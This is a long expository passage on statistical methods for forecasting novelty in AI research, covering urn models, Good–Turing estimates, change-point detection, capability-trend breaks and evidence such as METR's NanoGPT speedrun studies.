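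Stronger triggering can make the expected probability of novelty rise, which no exchangeable model allows. Suppose the urn starts with two balls, with ρ = 1, ρ̃ = 0 and ν = 5, and the first ten draws all have the same colour. The urn then holds ten balls of that colour and seven undrawn colours, so the chance of a new colour is 7/17, or 0.41. After the next draw, the chance will be 12/23 if that draw gives a new colour and 7/18 if it doesn't, so its expected value is 0.44. In the long run the chance approaches 0.80. A forecaster who believes a field is in this position should expect novelty to become more common.

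### What a fitted growth curve cannot distinguish

A good fit between the urn's power law and the number of kinds over time does not establish triggering, because a world without feedback can produce the same type of curve. Tria and colleagues point out that random sampling from fixed shares does so, provided that the shares decline as a suitable power of their rank.

We also cannot tell from the curve whether the order of the observations matters. Santoro, Petri and Tria (2025) show in *Universalities in the Avalanche Dynamics of Novelties and Non-Novelties* that when ν is smaller than ρ, the exponent is ν/ρ whatever the value of ρ̃. Whether the observations are exchangeable depends on ρ̃, so we cannot infer it from the exponent.

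Even the full curve can be nearly useless for this purpose. Take two urns that each start with eight balls and have ρ̃ = 2. The first has ρ = 6 and ν = 3 and is exchangeable. The second has ρ = 2 and ν = 1 and is not. If we treat the draws as continuous, as Santoro and colleagues do to derive their growth curves, both urns have exactly the same curve:

$$n = k + \tfrac{3}{16}k^2$$

This gives 8 kinds after 20 observations, as in the running record. Drawing the balls one at a time gives slightly different averages, about 9.0 kinds for the first urn and 8.4 for the second. But the number of kinds in a single record from the first urn has a standard deviation of about 3.1, which is too large for one record to show this difference.

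With 20 observations and 8 kinds, both urns also give a novelty probability of 0.25. They disagree about the known kinds.

| Next observation | Exchangeable urn | Other urn |
|---|---|---|
| A new kind | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| The kind seen six times | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| One particular singleton | 0.023 | 0.047 |

A forecaster who needs only the probability that the next observation will be new could use either urn. But the two urns differ by a factor of two on how likely a one-off result is to get a successor, and the growth curve doesn't help to choose between them.

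### Evidence from books, music and online records

Tests of triggering need long sequences with reliable dates, and most such sequences record everyday activity online. Tria and colleagues used four sources: English books from Project Gutenberg, songs that 1,000 users of the music site Last.fm played, edits to Wikipedia, and about 140 million tags on the bookmarking site Delicious. In most of this work, a novelty is something new to a person or a collection rather than to the world, such as a song that a listener plays for the first time.

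In all four sources, the number of different items grew roughly as a power of the length of the sequence, with exponents from 0.45 for the books to 0.78 for the tags. For the reasons above, this is weak evidence of triggering. The more informative test was whether related novelties appeared in clusters.

In the Last.fm data, Tria and colleagues kept only the first time each user played each song, and labelled each song by artist. They then measured how evenly an artist's songs were spread over the sequence. For an artist with four entries, they divided the sequence from that artist's first entry onwards into four equal parts. One entry in each part gives a score of 1, all four in one part gives 0, and a split of 2, 1, 1 and 0 gives 0.75. They compared these scores with scores from two kinds of shuffle, one of the whole sequence and one of only the part after an artist's first appearance.

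The real sequences were more clustered than either shuffled version, and the pattern also held in Wikipedia and for individual users. This comparison works like the permutation test for the running record. It is good evidence that the order matters, but weaker evidence that one novelty caused the next. Three listeners showed especially strong clustering for artists with about ten entries, which Tria and colleagues suggest may reflect the length of an album. Someone who plays an album from start to finish produces a cluster of new songs, even though the first song did not make the others possible. The researchers also acknowledge that they could observe only what people did, not the possibilities each novelty opened up.

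The simple urn cannot produce such clusters, because it adds new colours without making them likely to come up soon. Tria and colleagues therefore gave the balls labels. All the colours that enter the urn together share a label. For each draw, balls related to the previous one keep their full weight, and the weight of every other ball is multiplied by η, which is at most 1. When η = 1, the model is the original urn. When η is smaller, a draw tends to lead to related draws, and the model reproduces the clustering in the data.

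A later test by Tria and colleagues gave mixed results. They reused the Gutenberg, Last.fm and Delicious data but replaced Wikipedia with Twitter hashtags. They cut each source into many sequences of equal length and measured how much the number of different items varied between sequences. Shuffling the items within each sequence left this variation almost unchanged for Twitter and Delicious, even though the earlier study had found clustering in Delicious. It clearly changed the variation for books and Last.fm, and the researchers could not fully explain why. Order may therefore affect which items come next without much affecting how many are new. If so, an exchangeable rule could still give a reasonable novelty probability.

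Santoro and colleagues looked at bursts, meaning runs of consecutive novelties, and at the gaps between them. They used seven series:

- repositories and active users on the software platform GitHub;
- hashtags and active users on Twitter;
- songs on Last.fm;
- the text of 40,000 Wikipedia pages;
- 1,000 long books from Project Gutenberg.

They fitted the exchangeable version of the urn to each growth curve and used it to predict the lengths of the gaps. This was a fair test because they had not fitted the model to the gaps.

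The predictions closely matched all four GitHub and Twitter series. Last.fm had slightly more long gaps than predicted, and the books and Wikipedia had many more. But the same model fitted individual Wikipedia pages well. When the researchers simulated each page separately and joined the results end to end, they reproduced the long gaps in the full collection. This also worked for the long gaps in the books, but not the short ones. Much of the apparent departure from exchangeability therefore came from joining texts with different vocabularies, and can be explained without one novelty triggering another. A record of AI developments spanning several periods could mislead a forecaster in the same way.

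The order of draws can also matter for reasons unrelated to new kinds. Aletti and Crimaldi studied how often Twitter users shared existing posts. In their model, a post's weight grew in proportion to its number of shares up to a threshold, and after that only with the square root. Repeating a popular post therefore adds fewer balls to the urn than repeating an obscure one, so swapping two draws can change the probability of the sequence even if new posts trigger nothing. A test that rejects exchangeability may have detected this slower growth in weight instead of feedback.

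### Fuzzing and adaptive bias

In some software testing, the feedback is deliberate. A program called a fuzzer runs other software on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to find crashes. If it generates every input independently by the same random procedure, the sequence is exchangeable, and the Good–Turing formula estimates the chance that the next input will reach a new part of the code. Many modern fuzzers are guided, meaning that they save any input that reaches new code and make small changes to it to try to reach more.

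Suppose a program checks a four-letter password one letter at a time, and each correct letter leads to a new part of the code. A tester has tried 1,000 random inputs. Many had the first letter right, but only the last input had the first two right. If we classify the inputs by how far they got, there is one singleton, so the Good–Turing estimate is 1/1,000.

If the tester continues with random inputs, the chance of getting at least three letters right on the next attempt is 1/26³, or about 1 in 17,600. A guided fuzzer would instead keep the last input and change one letter at random. It would pick the third position with probability 1/4 and the right letter with probability 1/26, so its chance is 1 in 104, about 170 times the chance with random inputs and nearly ten times the Good–Turing estimate.

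*Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) calls this problem *adaptive bias*. It found that estimators designed for unguided fuzzing systematically and substantially underestimate the chance of further discoveries in guided fuzzing. A tester who used such an estimate to decide when to stop could stop far too early.

The bias arises because the estimate reflects the fuzzer's average behaviour so far, while the forecast is for a fuzzer that now has a better starting point. Under exchangeability, new evidence may raise or lower the chance of a discovery specified in advance, but the expected value of that chance stays the same. In guided fuzzing, the chance tends to rise because the fuzzer builds on what it has found.

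AI research also builds on its own results, but the comparison with fuzzing has limits. A fuzzer's log includes every failed input, and the tester knows exactly when the fuzzer reused an earlier input. AI researchers seldom publish either kind of information. They can also use up the easy discoveries in a field, which lowers the chance of new ones. We therefore can't assume that a Good–Turing estimate for AI is too low.

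### Feedback from AI to AI research

AI systems now help to build their successors, which adds another route for feedback. The effect on a novelty estimate depends on whether AI changes what researchers find. If AI makes research faster without changing the mix of results, exchangeability can still hold. But if it changes the mix, for instance by making some kinds of discovery much easier than others, the order of the record matters.

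Most of the debate is about speed, and people often use the term "recursive self-improvement" for it. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a note published by METR, Whitfill and Cunningham (2026) point out that some people use the term for any feedback from a model's capabilities to the improvement of models. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for improvement without human help. Whitfill and Cunningham avoid the term and ask how strong the feedback is.

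Whether the feedback sustains itself depends on its strength. Suppose a 1% gain in capability speeds up research enough to produce a further gain of 0.5%, which leads to another 0.25%, and so on. The gains shrink toward zero and total 2%. If each gain instead led to another at least as large, the process would sustain itself. Whitfill and Cunningham think the effect of better models on the rate of algorithmic progress is the most uncertain link. They list several reasons why an acceleration might die out, such as shortages of data, computing power or experiments, but they find none of them overwhelming and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

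The strength of this feedback is hard to measure using evidence from inside the laboratories. Anthropic reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. In a July 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies that coding agents have more than doubled the productivity of individual researchers. Even if he is right, a company whose researchers are twice as productive may not make discoveries twice as fast, because they may have to wait for computing power or run into harder problems.

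Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its own AI progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. DeepMind attributed the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and organisational investment. The forecasting company FutureSearch notes that the model's documentation lists DeepMind's thresholds for both automating and accelerating machine-learning research as not reached.

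About seven weeks later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said in an interview that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, 2026). The article describes this self-improvement as AI helping scientists to design, train and debug the next systems, which is the broadest of the meanings that Whitfill and Cunningham list.

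With that meaning, both statements could be true. AI may contribute a great deal to each new model while progress stays on trend, if the remaining problems are getting harder or if the trend already includes help from earlier models. Conditions may also have changed between October and late November. The October report is more useful evidence about speed because it refers to a measured index, whereas Kavukcuoglu's statement includes no estimate of how fast progress would have been without AI. Together they make it likely that feedback exists, but they don't show how strong it is.

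### AI contributions to the NanoGPT speedrun

To find out whether AI changes the kinds of discovery, a forecaster needs a record that describes each entry and identifies who made it. The NanoGPT speedrun nearly provides one. In this public contest, contestants try to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight graphics processors. They start from the current fastest entry, much as a guided fuzzer starts from a saved input.

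METR's *Evidence on AI R&D Progress from NanoGPT* (2026) covers 77 records set by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. These records cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up. METR used an AI coding tool to help classify each record by how deep the idea was and whether the contributor had imported, adapted or invented it.

Only one of the first 20 records was an invention, compared with about 19 of the 57 later ones. If these 20 inventions had been spread randomly among the records, the chance of at most one falling in the first 20 would be about 0.009. This somewhat overstates the evidence, because METR may have chosen where to divide the records after seeing the pattern. The shift also doesn't prove that earlier inventions triggered later ones. METR's explanation is that early contestants were catching up with published research, and had to invent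 more techniques of their own once they had used the ones they could borrow.

Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent along with a human. One agent discovered that the software had been silently ignoring one of its settings, an error that humans had missed for months. METR rated all four contributions as shallow or moderate, and none was an invention. But all four came after the first 20 records, and four of those later records picked at random would include no inventions about 19% of the time. METR likewise concludes that four cases can't show that agents have shallower ideas than humans. It also doesn't know how many attempts failed or how much the humans directed the work.

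In July, METR (2026) tested six agents directly by giving each up to about $10,000 to improve on a record from March 2026. It then estimated the budget a human would have needed for the same improvement, called the agent's "expenditure horizon". Interviews with two leading contestants suggested that a human needs about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500, for each 1% improvement.

GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress, and their apparent gains disappeared when METR checked them. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 improved the record, but the longest horizon was only about $3,000, equivalent to a gain of a little over 1%. METR concludes that agents working alone did not dramatically affect progress in the speedrun, although humans working with agents might do much better.

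METR interprets such results with a model of apple picking, in which agents can reach only some of the fruit. They work cheaply until they have picked what they can reach, and then spending more on them achieves little. This is the opposite of the urn with triggering, because each discovery leaves fewer for the same agent to make. If this describes AI research well, each new AI model should produce a burst of discoveries followed by a decline, until a stronger one arrives. A forecaster who ignored the depletion would overestimate the chance of a new discovery within each burst and underestimate it when the next AI model arrived.

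The test may already be out of date. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that the test did not include the newer models Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5. The two older models in the test achieved nothing while the two best ones made real gains, so one generation's results are a poor predictor of the next generation's.

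## Splitting the record at change points

If the order of a record matters because the process changed partway through, a forecaster can split the record where the change happened, at a *change point*, or break. Each stretch, or *regime*, is then exchangeable by itself. If the breaks are known, this is the same as grouping by period. Usually they aren't, and the forecaster has to estimate them from the same short record used to make the forecast.

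### The product partition model

The statisticians Daniel Barry and John Hartigan set out the standard Bayesian model in the early 1990s. In its simplest form, a break comes before each entry after the first with the same probability h, and the regimes are independent of one another. For a record of n entries with b breaks, this gives

$$P(\text{record and breaks}) = h^b(1-h)^{n-1-b} \times P(\text{stretch } 1) \times P(\text{stretch } 2) \times \cdots \times P(\text{stretch } b+1)$$

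The *product partition model* gets its name from multiplying the prior probability of breaks in exactly those places by the probability of each stretch under an exchangeable model.

A record of three game-playing advances followed by three translation advances, GGGTTT, shows how the model finds a break. With a flat prior over the shares, the sequence has probability 1/140 as a single stretch. If we cut it in the middle, GGG and TTT each have probability 1/4, so their joint probability is 1/16, or 8.75 times as high. The alternating sequence GTGTGT also has probability 1/140 as one stretch, but the same cut lowers it to 1/144. A cut raises the probability only if the stretches on either side differ enough in their mix of advances.

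There are 524,288 ways to cut a record of 20 entries into consecutive stretches. Because the formula is a product, a computer only has to calculate the probabilities of 210 stretches and can combine them efficiently. Barry and Hartigan also treated h as unknown and gave it a prior.

Independence between regimes is too strong an assumption for records of kinds. If each regime drew its kinds from a separate, unlimited supply, no kind could appear both before and after a change point, but advances in translation continued after neural networks arrived. One solution is to let the regimes share an urn, as the laboratories do in the hierarchical Pitman–Yor model.

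### Updating the run length

A forecaster mainly needs to know how long the present regime has lasted, because that determines which past entries are still relevant. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, call this the run length and derive an exact way to update its probability after every observation. Counting the run length as the number of entries since the last break, each update has three steps:

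1. Before the next entry, each possible run continues with probability 1 − h. With probability h, a new run starts.
2. When the entry arrives, multiply the probability of each run by the chance that the run gave to that entry.
3. Divide all the results by their sum, so that they add up to one.

The forecast for the next entry is the average of the forecasts from all possible runs, weighted by their probabilities. A run that predicted recent entries badly loses weight, so the forecast gradually stops depending on entries from before the suspected break. *Thompson Sampling in Switching Environments with Bayesian Online Change Point Detection* (2013) notes that Paul Fearnhead and Zhen Liu found the same method independently.

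*Active multi-fidelity Bayesian online changepoint detection* (2021) describes two assumptions that keep the calculation short. The first is that, given the current run length, the chance of a break does not depend on earlier observations. The second is that the lengths and contents of earlier runs do not affect the next observation. The first assumption leaves out feedback, because it means a discovery cannot make a break more likely.

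The chance of a break may still depend on the regime's age, or run length. *Unsupervised Change Point Detection for heterogeneous sensor signals* (2023) describes a hazard function that gives the chance of a break at each run length. This suits a forecaster who thinks that an approach to AI becomes more likely to end the longer it lasts, a belief that no mixture of Markov chains can express. Most records of AI would begin in the middle of a regime, and *A Review of Changepoint Detection Models* (2019) gives a starting distribution over run lengths for that case.

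### A suspected break in the running record

In the late-singleton ordering of the running record, the last five entries are new, new, known, new and new. Suppose a forecaster suspects a break just before them.

The pooled Good–Turing estimate ignores the break and gives 0.20. Applying Good–Turing to the last five entries alone is no better. Each is of a different kind, so all five are singletons within that stretch and the estimate is 5/5, or 1. This would make a new kind certain, even though one of the five was of a kind already on the record. Good's warning about small samples applies after every break, because each new regime starts with a short record.

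To get a usable estimate, the forecaster can make a further assumption, that each entry in the new regime independently has the same unknown probability of being a kind that is new to the whole record. If four of the five entries so far are new kinds, Laplace's rule gives a probability of (4 + 1)/(5 + 2), or 5/7, that the next entry will be one too.

"New" and "known" marks don't usually behave like coin tosses, even within an exchangeable regime. They do if each entry either repeats a kind from before the break or belongs to a new kind that never recurs. If new kinds can recur, some later entries will repeat them, and 5/7 is too high. Restarting the two-parameter rule at the break, with α = 0.5 and θ = 1, gives 3.5/6, or 0.58. Even that is the chance of a kind not seen since the break, which could include kinds seen before it.

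The forecaster must also allow for the possibility that there was no break. If the probability that the break is real is 0.7, the estimate is

**0.7 × 5/7 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.56**

The online method shows how a figure like 0.7 could arise. Suppose the first 15 entries belong to one regime, which follows the two-parameter rule with the same α and θ, and any new regime follows the coin model. Good–Turing can't describe the old regime here because the first 15 entries contain no singletons, so it would assign novelty a probability of zero. With h = 0.05, the probability of a break since entry 15 changes as follows.

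| Entry | Kind | Chance of this result in the old regime | Probability of a break since entry 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | New | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| 17 | New | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| 18 | Known | 0.78 | 0.21 |
| 19 | New | 0.21 | 0.45 |
| 20 | New | 0.23 | 0.71 |

The single known kind at entry 18 offsets much of the evidence from the two entries before it. After entry 20, the most probable start of the current run is entry 16, with a probability of only 0.35. Averaging over all possible runs gives a novelty probability of 0.57, so the simpler calculation was a good approximation.

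The probability of a break and the novelty probability both depend heavily on h. They are 0.30 and 0.38 with h = 0.01, and 0.86 and 0.63 with h = 0.10. Twenty entries are too few to determine which value is right, so the forecaster's opinion about how often AI research changes affects both probabilities as much as the late singletons do.

Another break could come before the next entry. Suppose the chance of this is 0.1 and the forecaster knows nothing about the regime that would follow, so the novelty probability in that regime could be anything from 0 to 1. The estimate then becomes a range, from 0.9 × 0.56 ≈ 0.50 to 0.9 × 0.56 + 0.1 ≈ 0.60.

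### Reasoning models and the acceleration of 2024

To judge how common breaks are, a forecaster can look at longer series, and the best available ones measure what AI models can do. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for a change of pace in four of them:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale;
- METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes half the time;
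- an index built from several mathematics benchmarks;
- an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models get five attempts to submit working code, without external tools.

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each series. The simplest was a straight line, and the most extreme was a hyperbola, which becomes infinite at a finite date. Between them were four smoothly accelerating curves and two variants of the straight line. One variant used a statistical criterion to decide whether and where to break the line. The other fitted separate lines to reasoning models, which produce a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, and to all other models.

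A curve with more parameters nearly always fits past data better, so Epoch AI judged the curves on data not used to fit them. It fitted each curve to the early part of a series, compared its predictions with all the later results, then added one more observation and repeated the process. The main criterion was the average error over the following six months. Epoch AI also checked whether dropping single observations, or blocks of a tenth of the data, changed which curve ranked first.

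Three of the four measures had accelerated. The separate lines predicted best across these three, with a jump in level when reasoning models arrived and a trend two to three times as steep afterwards. The fourth, WeirdML, had not accelerated, and a single line fitted it best.

This is good evidence that the pace changed, but weaker evidence that it changed suddenly, because several of the smooth curves predicted individual measures about as well. The test hid later scores from each curve, but it could not remove all hindsight, because the researchers already knew that reasoning models were important when they put those models in a separate group.

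Epoch AI mentions other limits. Labs began to use more computing power per answer and more reinforcement learning at about the same time, so the label "reasoning" may cover several changes. The three measures that accelerated all focus on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and reinforcement learning works well. WeirdML may not have shown the acceleration because its restrictions differ from the conditions in which labs train models, but it also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a break reliably.

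In an update based on data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that ECI scores were rising by 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others. The trend lines were fitted to only 13 and 10 models respectively, each of which had the top score in its group when it was released. Extended to the start of 2027, the steeper line reaches about 170 and the other about 147, so a forecast depends far more on which regime it assumes than on the scatter around either line.

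The date of the break is less certain. An earlier Epoch AI analysis put it in April 2024 for the ECI, with growth 90% faster afterwards, and in October 2024 for METR's time horizon, with growth 40% faster. OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, five months too late to have caused a break in April.

METR's time horizons are uncertain, but this uncertainty affects the trend less than the individual values. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons to allow for uncertainty about how long humans need for each task. A systematic error in these times as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower a horizon by a factor of 2.3, but the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR recruited more skilled people to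 time the harder tasks, a bias that remains untested.

### Whose trend changed

All these trends follow the best model from any company, so a change at the leading company can look like a change in the whole field. The blogger nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that the 2024 break was an acceleration at OpenAI, which then led the field for a while. Anthropic's models did not speed up until late 2025, when they did so by a similar factor of about two.

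Epoch AI's scores roughly support this. Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year from February 2024 to September 2025, then by about 22 points a year until June 2026. On this account, each company sped up once, rather than the whole field speeding up twice. The timing differed perhaps because each company began large-scale reinforcement learning at a different time.

The distinction matters for estimating h. If the same change reached two laboratories in turn, a forecaster who counts it as two breaks will expect the next break too soon.

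### The fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss

A second possible break comes from a different type of measurement, pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training a language model, in which it learns to predict text. The loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of this loss for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code (Pachocki, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, 2026).

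Two days later, METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to these data. The logarithm of the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

*gw's Shortform* (2026), by the LessWrong user gw, offers a less dramatic explanation than a lasting change of pace. gw points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as the result of two years of research coming together. OpenAI could have solved its pretraining problems, applied the accumulated research all at once, and then used computing power that was already available. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but considers it the default explanation that others must improve on.

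The faster decline should continue if it marks a new regime. If OpenAI was instead working through a backlog, the decline should slow once the backlog is gone. There is less than a year of data since February, and the steeper line fits both explanations.

Pretraining loss also didn't change pace at the same time as the other measures. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with the reasoning model o3. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that pretraining loss does not depend on this later stage of training. The loss therefore could not have reflected the main change of 2024.

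In 2026, by contrast, the loss changed pace while two capability indices stayed on trend. METR researchers hypothesized in December that models differ in how well they use additional output, according to a Swedish news report, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The capability measures may also be losing precision. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

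### Whether the breaks share a cause in the measurements

The three measures accelerated together, but their breaks may amount to only one piece of evidence, because all three measures rely heavily on programming or mathematics tasks with checkable answers. If labs started training their models on tasks like those in the benchmarks, all three would rise faster even if progress on other work had not changed.

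The scale is another possible source of error. Epoch AI's mathematics index assumes that a model's chance of answering a question correctly follows an S-shaped curve in its ability. On a standard question, abilities of 0, 1 and 2 correspond to chances of 50%, 73% and 88%. The steps in ability are equal because the formula defines them that way, and a different formula could add or remove a bend in the trend.

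A distorted scale can't easily explain the whole pattern, though, because reasoning models and other models overlapped for several months and Epoch AI scored both on the same scale. The reasoning model o1 scored 143 in December 2024, while GPT-4.5, the last model in the non-reasoning group, scored 138 in February 2025. Training aimed at the benchmarks is harder to rule out. Progress on WeirdML did not accelerate, which is what we would expect if such training were part of the explanation. Pretraining loss avoids this problem, but its break came in 2026, so it can't confirm one in 2024.

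### Faster progress and new kinds

A break in a capability trend does not by itself show a break in the rate of new kinds. Capability scores can rise faster because labs spend more on one familiar method. Every new model would then be of a known kind, and the novelty probability would fall while the trend became steeper. Scores could also stay on trend during a period with many new methods, if most of them replaced older ones without improving on them much.

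Counts of discoveries are closer to the data needed for a novelty estimate, but the pace of discovery and the pace of capability gains change at different times. In METR's counts, the number of software vulnerabilities found rose sharply in 2026, but solutions to Erdős's problems had already sped up in 2024, and METR has no good explanation for that. The largest waves of improved solutions in MIPLIB, a public library of optimisation problems, came in late 2019 and early 2020.

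A forecaster could use a break in a capability trend as a reason to look for a break in novelty at the same date. One advantage over searching the record itself is that the late singletons do not influence the choice of date. If a capability trend had changed just before entry 16 of the running record, the forecaster could reasonably raise the prior probability of a novelty break there. How far to raise it depends on how often the two types of break have coincided, and nobody seems to have a long enough record of kinds to find out.

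### Learning about the next regime from earlier ones

The range of 0.50 to 0.60 was based on the assumption that the forecaster knew nothing about the regime after the next break. Earlier regimes may offer some information about it if the forecaster treats the regimes themselves as exchangeable. Each regime then has its own novelty rate, drawn from a common distribution that the forecaster learns about from the regimes so far.

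The economists Hashem Pesaran, Davide Pettenuzzo and Allan Timmermann used this idea in *Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks* (2006). Their model estimates from past breaks how long regimes last and how much they differ, and it allows for further breaks during the forecast period. It forecast interest rates on US Treasury bills better than a range of alternatives.

The running record contains at most two regimes. Four of the first 15 entries were new, as were four of the last five, so the rates are 0.27 and 0.80, with an average of 0.53. Using this average for the unknown regime gives 0.9 × 0.56 + 0.1 × 0.53, which is still 0.56. But we can learn almost nothing about how much regimes vary from two regimes. The usual formula for a 95% prediction interval from two observations gives 0.53 ± 5.9, which covers the whole possible range from 0 to 1.

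Exchangeability alone supports the weak statement that a third regime has a one-in-three chance of having the highest rate so far, by the 1/n rule for records.

The frequency of breaks is almost as hard to estimate. The ECI trends rest on 23 models, with 22 gaps between them and one apparent break. If we ignore the overlap between the two groups and apply Laplace's rule, the chance of a break before the next top model is 2/24, or about 0.08, with a 90% range of 0.016 to 0.19. Even this is optimistic, since researchers paid attention to the series partly because it seemed to have a break.

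### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson applied similar reasoning to human history in *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000). He fitted three periods of steady exponential growth to estimates of world production over two million years.

| Mode | Time for production to double | Speed compared with the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | – |
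| Farming | 909 years | 246 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 144 times |

Hanson estimated how fast production would grow if another transition resembled these two. It would double every 16 days if the new mode were 144 times as fast as industry, and every 9 days if it were 246 times as fast. He considered this only weak evidence that such a mode could appear within a century.

Hanson in effect treats the *ratios* between successive growth rates as exchangeable, which makes another large acceleration the natural expectation. His forecast depends on this choice, because if the growth rates themselves were exchangeable, the next mode would have only a one-in-four chance of being faster than industry. The three rates do increase in order, but exchangeable rates would do so one time in six, so the record hardly favours one choice over the other. There are also only two ratios, and both depend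 on rough estimates of prehistoric production.

A forecaster of AI faces the same choice. The slope of the ECI trend rose from 6 points a year to 14. If the slopes are exchangeable, the next one could be lower than either. If the ratios between successive slopes are exchangeable, the next slope would be about 33 points a year, based on the only ratio available, which is about 2.3. The forecaster can't choose between these forecasts from the data alone, and so needs an argument about what causes regimes to change.

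### A regime unlike the earlier ones

Treating regimes as exchangeable assumes that the next one will be of the same type as the earlier ones, which may not be true of a paradigm shift. When farming began, no one could have predicted from the history of hunting how fast farming societies would grow. Forecasters could later have used the ratio between the growth rates of hunting and farming societies to predict the effect of industry fairly well, but they would have known to choose that ratio only with hindsight.

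AI research could enter a regime unlike any in its record. Lorica reports that OpenAI's chief scientist thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries. This prediction is about causes, so the number of earlier regimes is little evidence for or against it.

The next regime could also begin with an agreement between labs. As Kaplan describes it, Pachocki proposes that labs adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measures. Each lab would wait at a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. No earlier break in AI progress came from a deliberate pause of this type, so a forecaster who had learned only from past regimes would give the possibility too little weight. The pause might also change the mix of discoveries, because labs would have a reason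 to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss does not measure.

This ignorance matters more when more breaks could come before the development in question. With a 0.1 chance of a break before each entry, the chance of reaching the tenth entry from now without one is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. If the estimate of 0.56 still held without a break, and the forecaster again assumed nothing about later regimes, the probability that the tenth entry will be of a new kind could be anywhere from 0.20 to 0.85.

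## Novelty estimates without exchangeability

Without an assumption linking the next development to the record, any novelty probability from 0 to 1 fits the data. The running record fits equally well with a process that never produces another new kind after entry 20 and with one that produces only new kinds from then on.

*A probabilistic view on predictive constructions for Bayesian learning* (Berti, Dreassi and colleagues, 2022) explains a relevant theorem of Ionescu-Tulcea. A forecaster can choose any probabilities for the first observation, then for the second given the first, and so on, and exactly one probability distribution for the whole sequence will agree with these choices. Two forecasters can therefore agree on every probability for the first 20 entries, or the first 2,000, and both still be coherent if one then gives a new kind probability 0 and the other gives it probability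 1.

Exchangeability reduces this range to a single estimate, but it is hard to defend for AI. Several weaker assumptions lie in between.

### Conditionally identically distributed sequences

A sequence is *conditionally identically distributed* (c.i.d.) if, given the past, every future observation has the same distribution. Under this assumption, a forecaster who gives translation a 0.30 chance of being the next entry must also give it a 0.30 chance of being the tenth entry from now. New entries may change the forecast, but the forecaster can't expect it to rise or fall on average.

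A sequence is exchangeable if and only if it is both c.i.d. and stationary. In a stationary sequence, the probabilities for a run of observations don't depend on where the run starts. Some c.i.d. sequences are not stationary, so they are not exchangeable.

Bassetti, Crimaldi and Leisen (2008), in *Conditionally identically distributed species sampling sequences*, give a version for unknown kinds. Each observation i has a positive random weight Yᵢ, and the two-parameter rule becomes

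$$P(\text{new kind}) = \frac{\theta + \alpha k}{\theta + Y_1 + \cdots + Y_n}$$

The chance that a given known kind comes next is the total weight of its observations minus α, divided by the same denominator. If every weight is 1, this is the ordinary two-parameter rule, which gives the running record a novelty probability of 0.238 with α = 0.5 and θ = 1. If one of the six translation entries has a weight of 6 instead, the novelty probability falls to 5/26, or 0.192, and the chance that translation comes next rises from 0.26 to 0.40.

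In this construction, the weight of an entry must be independent of its kind and of everything before it. A forecaster therefore can't give an entry extra weight because it was new. This is a serious restriction if some discoveries make others possible. An example is the non-exchangeable urn with triggering that starts with two balls and has ρ = ρ̃ = 2 and ν = 1. After the first draw, the chance that the second has the same colour as the first is 0.50, but the chance that the third does is 0.46. These chances differ, so the sequence isn't c.i.d.

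With c.i.d. sequences, the forecaster also cannot expect novelty to become more common. The argument that ruled this out under exchangeability needed only that the next two observations be equally likely to be of a kind absent from the record, and the c.i.d. condition guarantees that. For one family, the generalized Ottawa sequences, Bassetti and colleagues also require that the novelty probability never rise, even after a run of new kinds.

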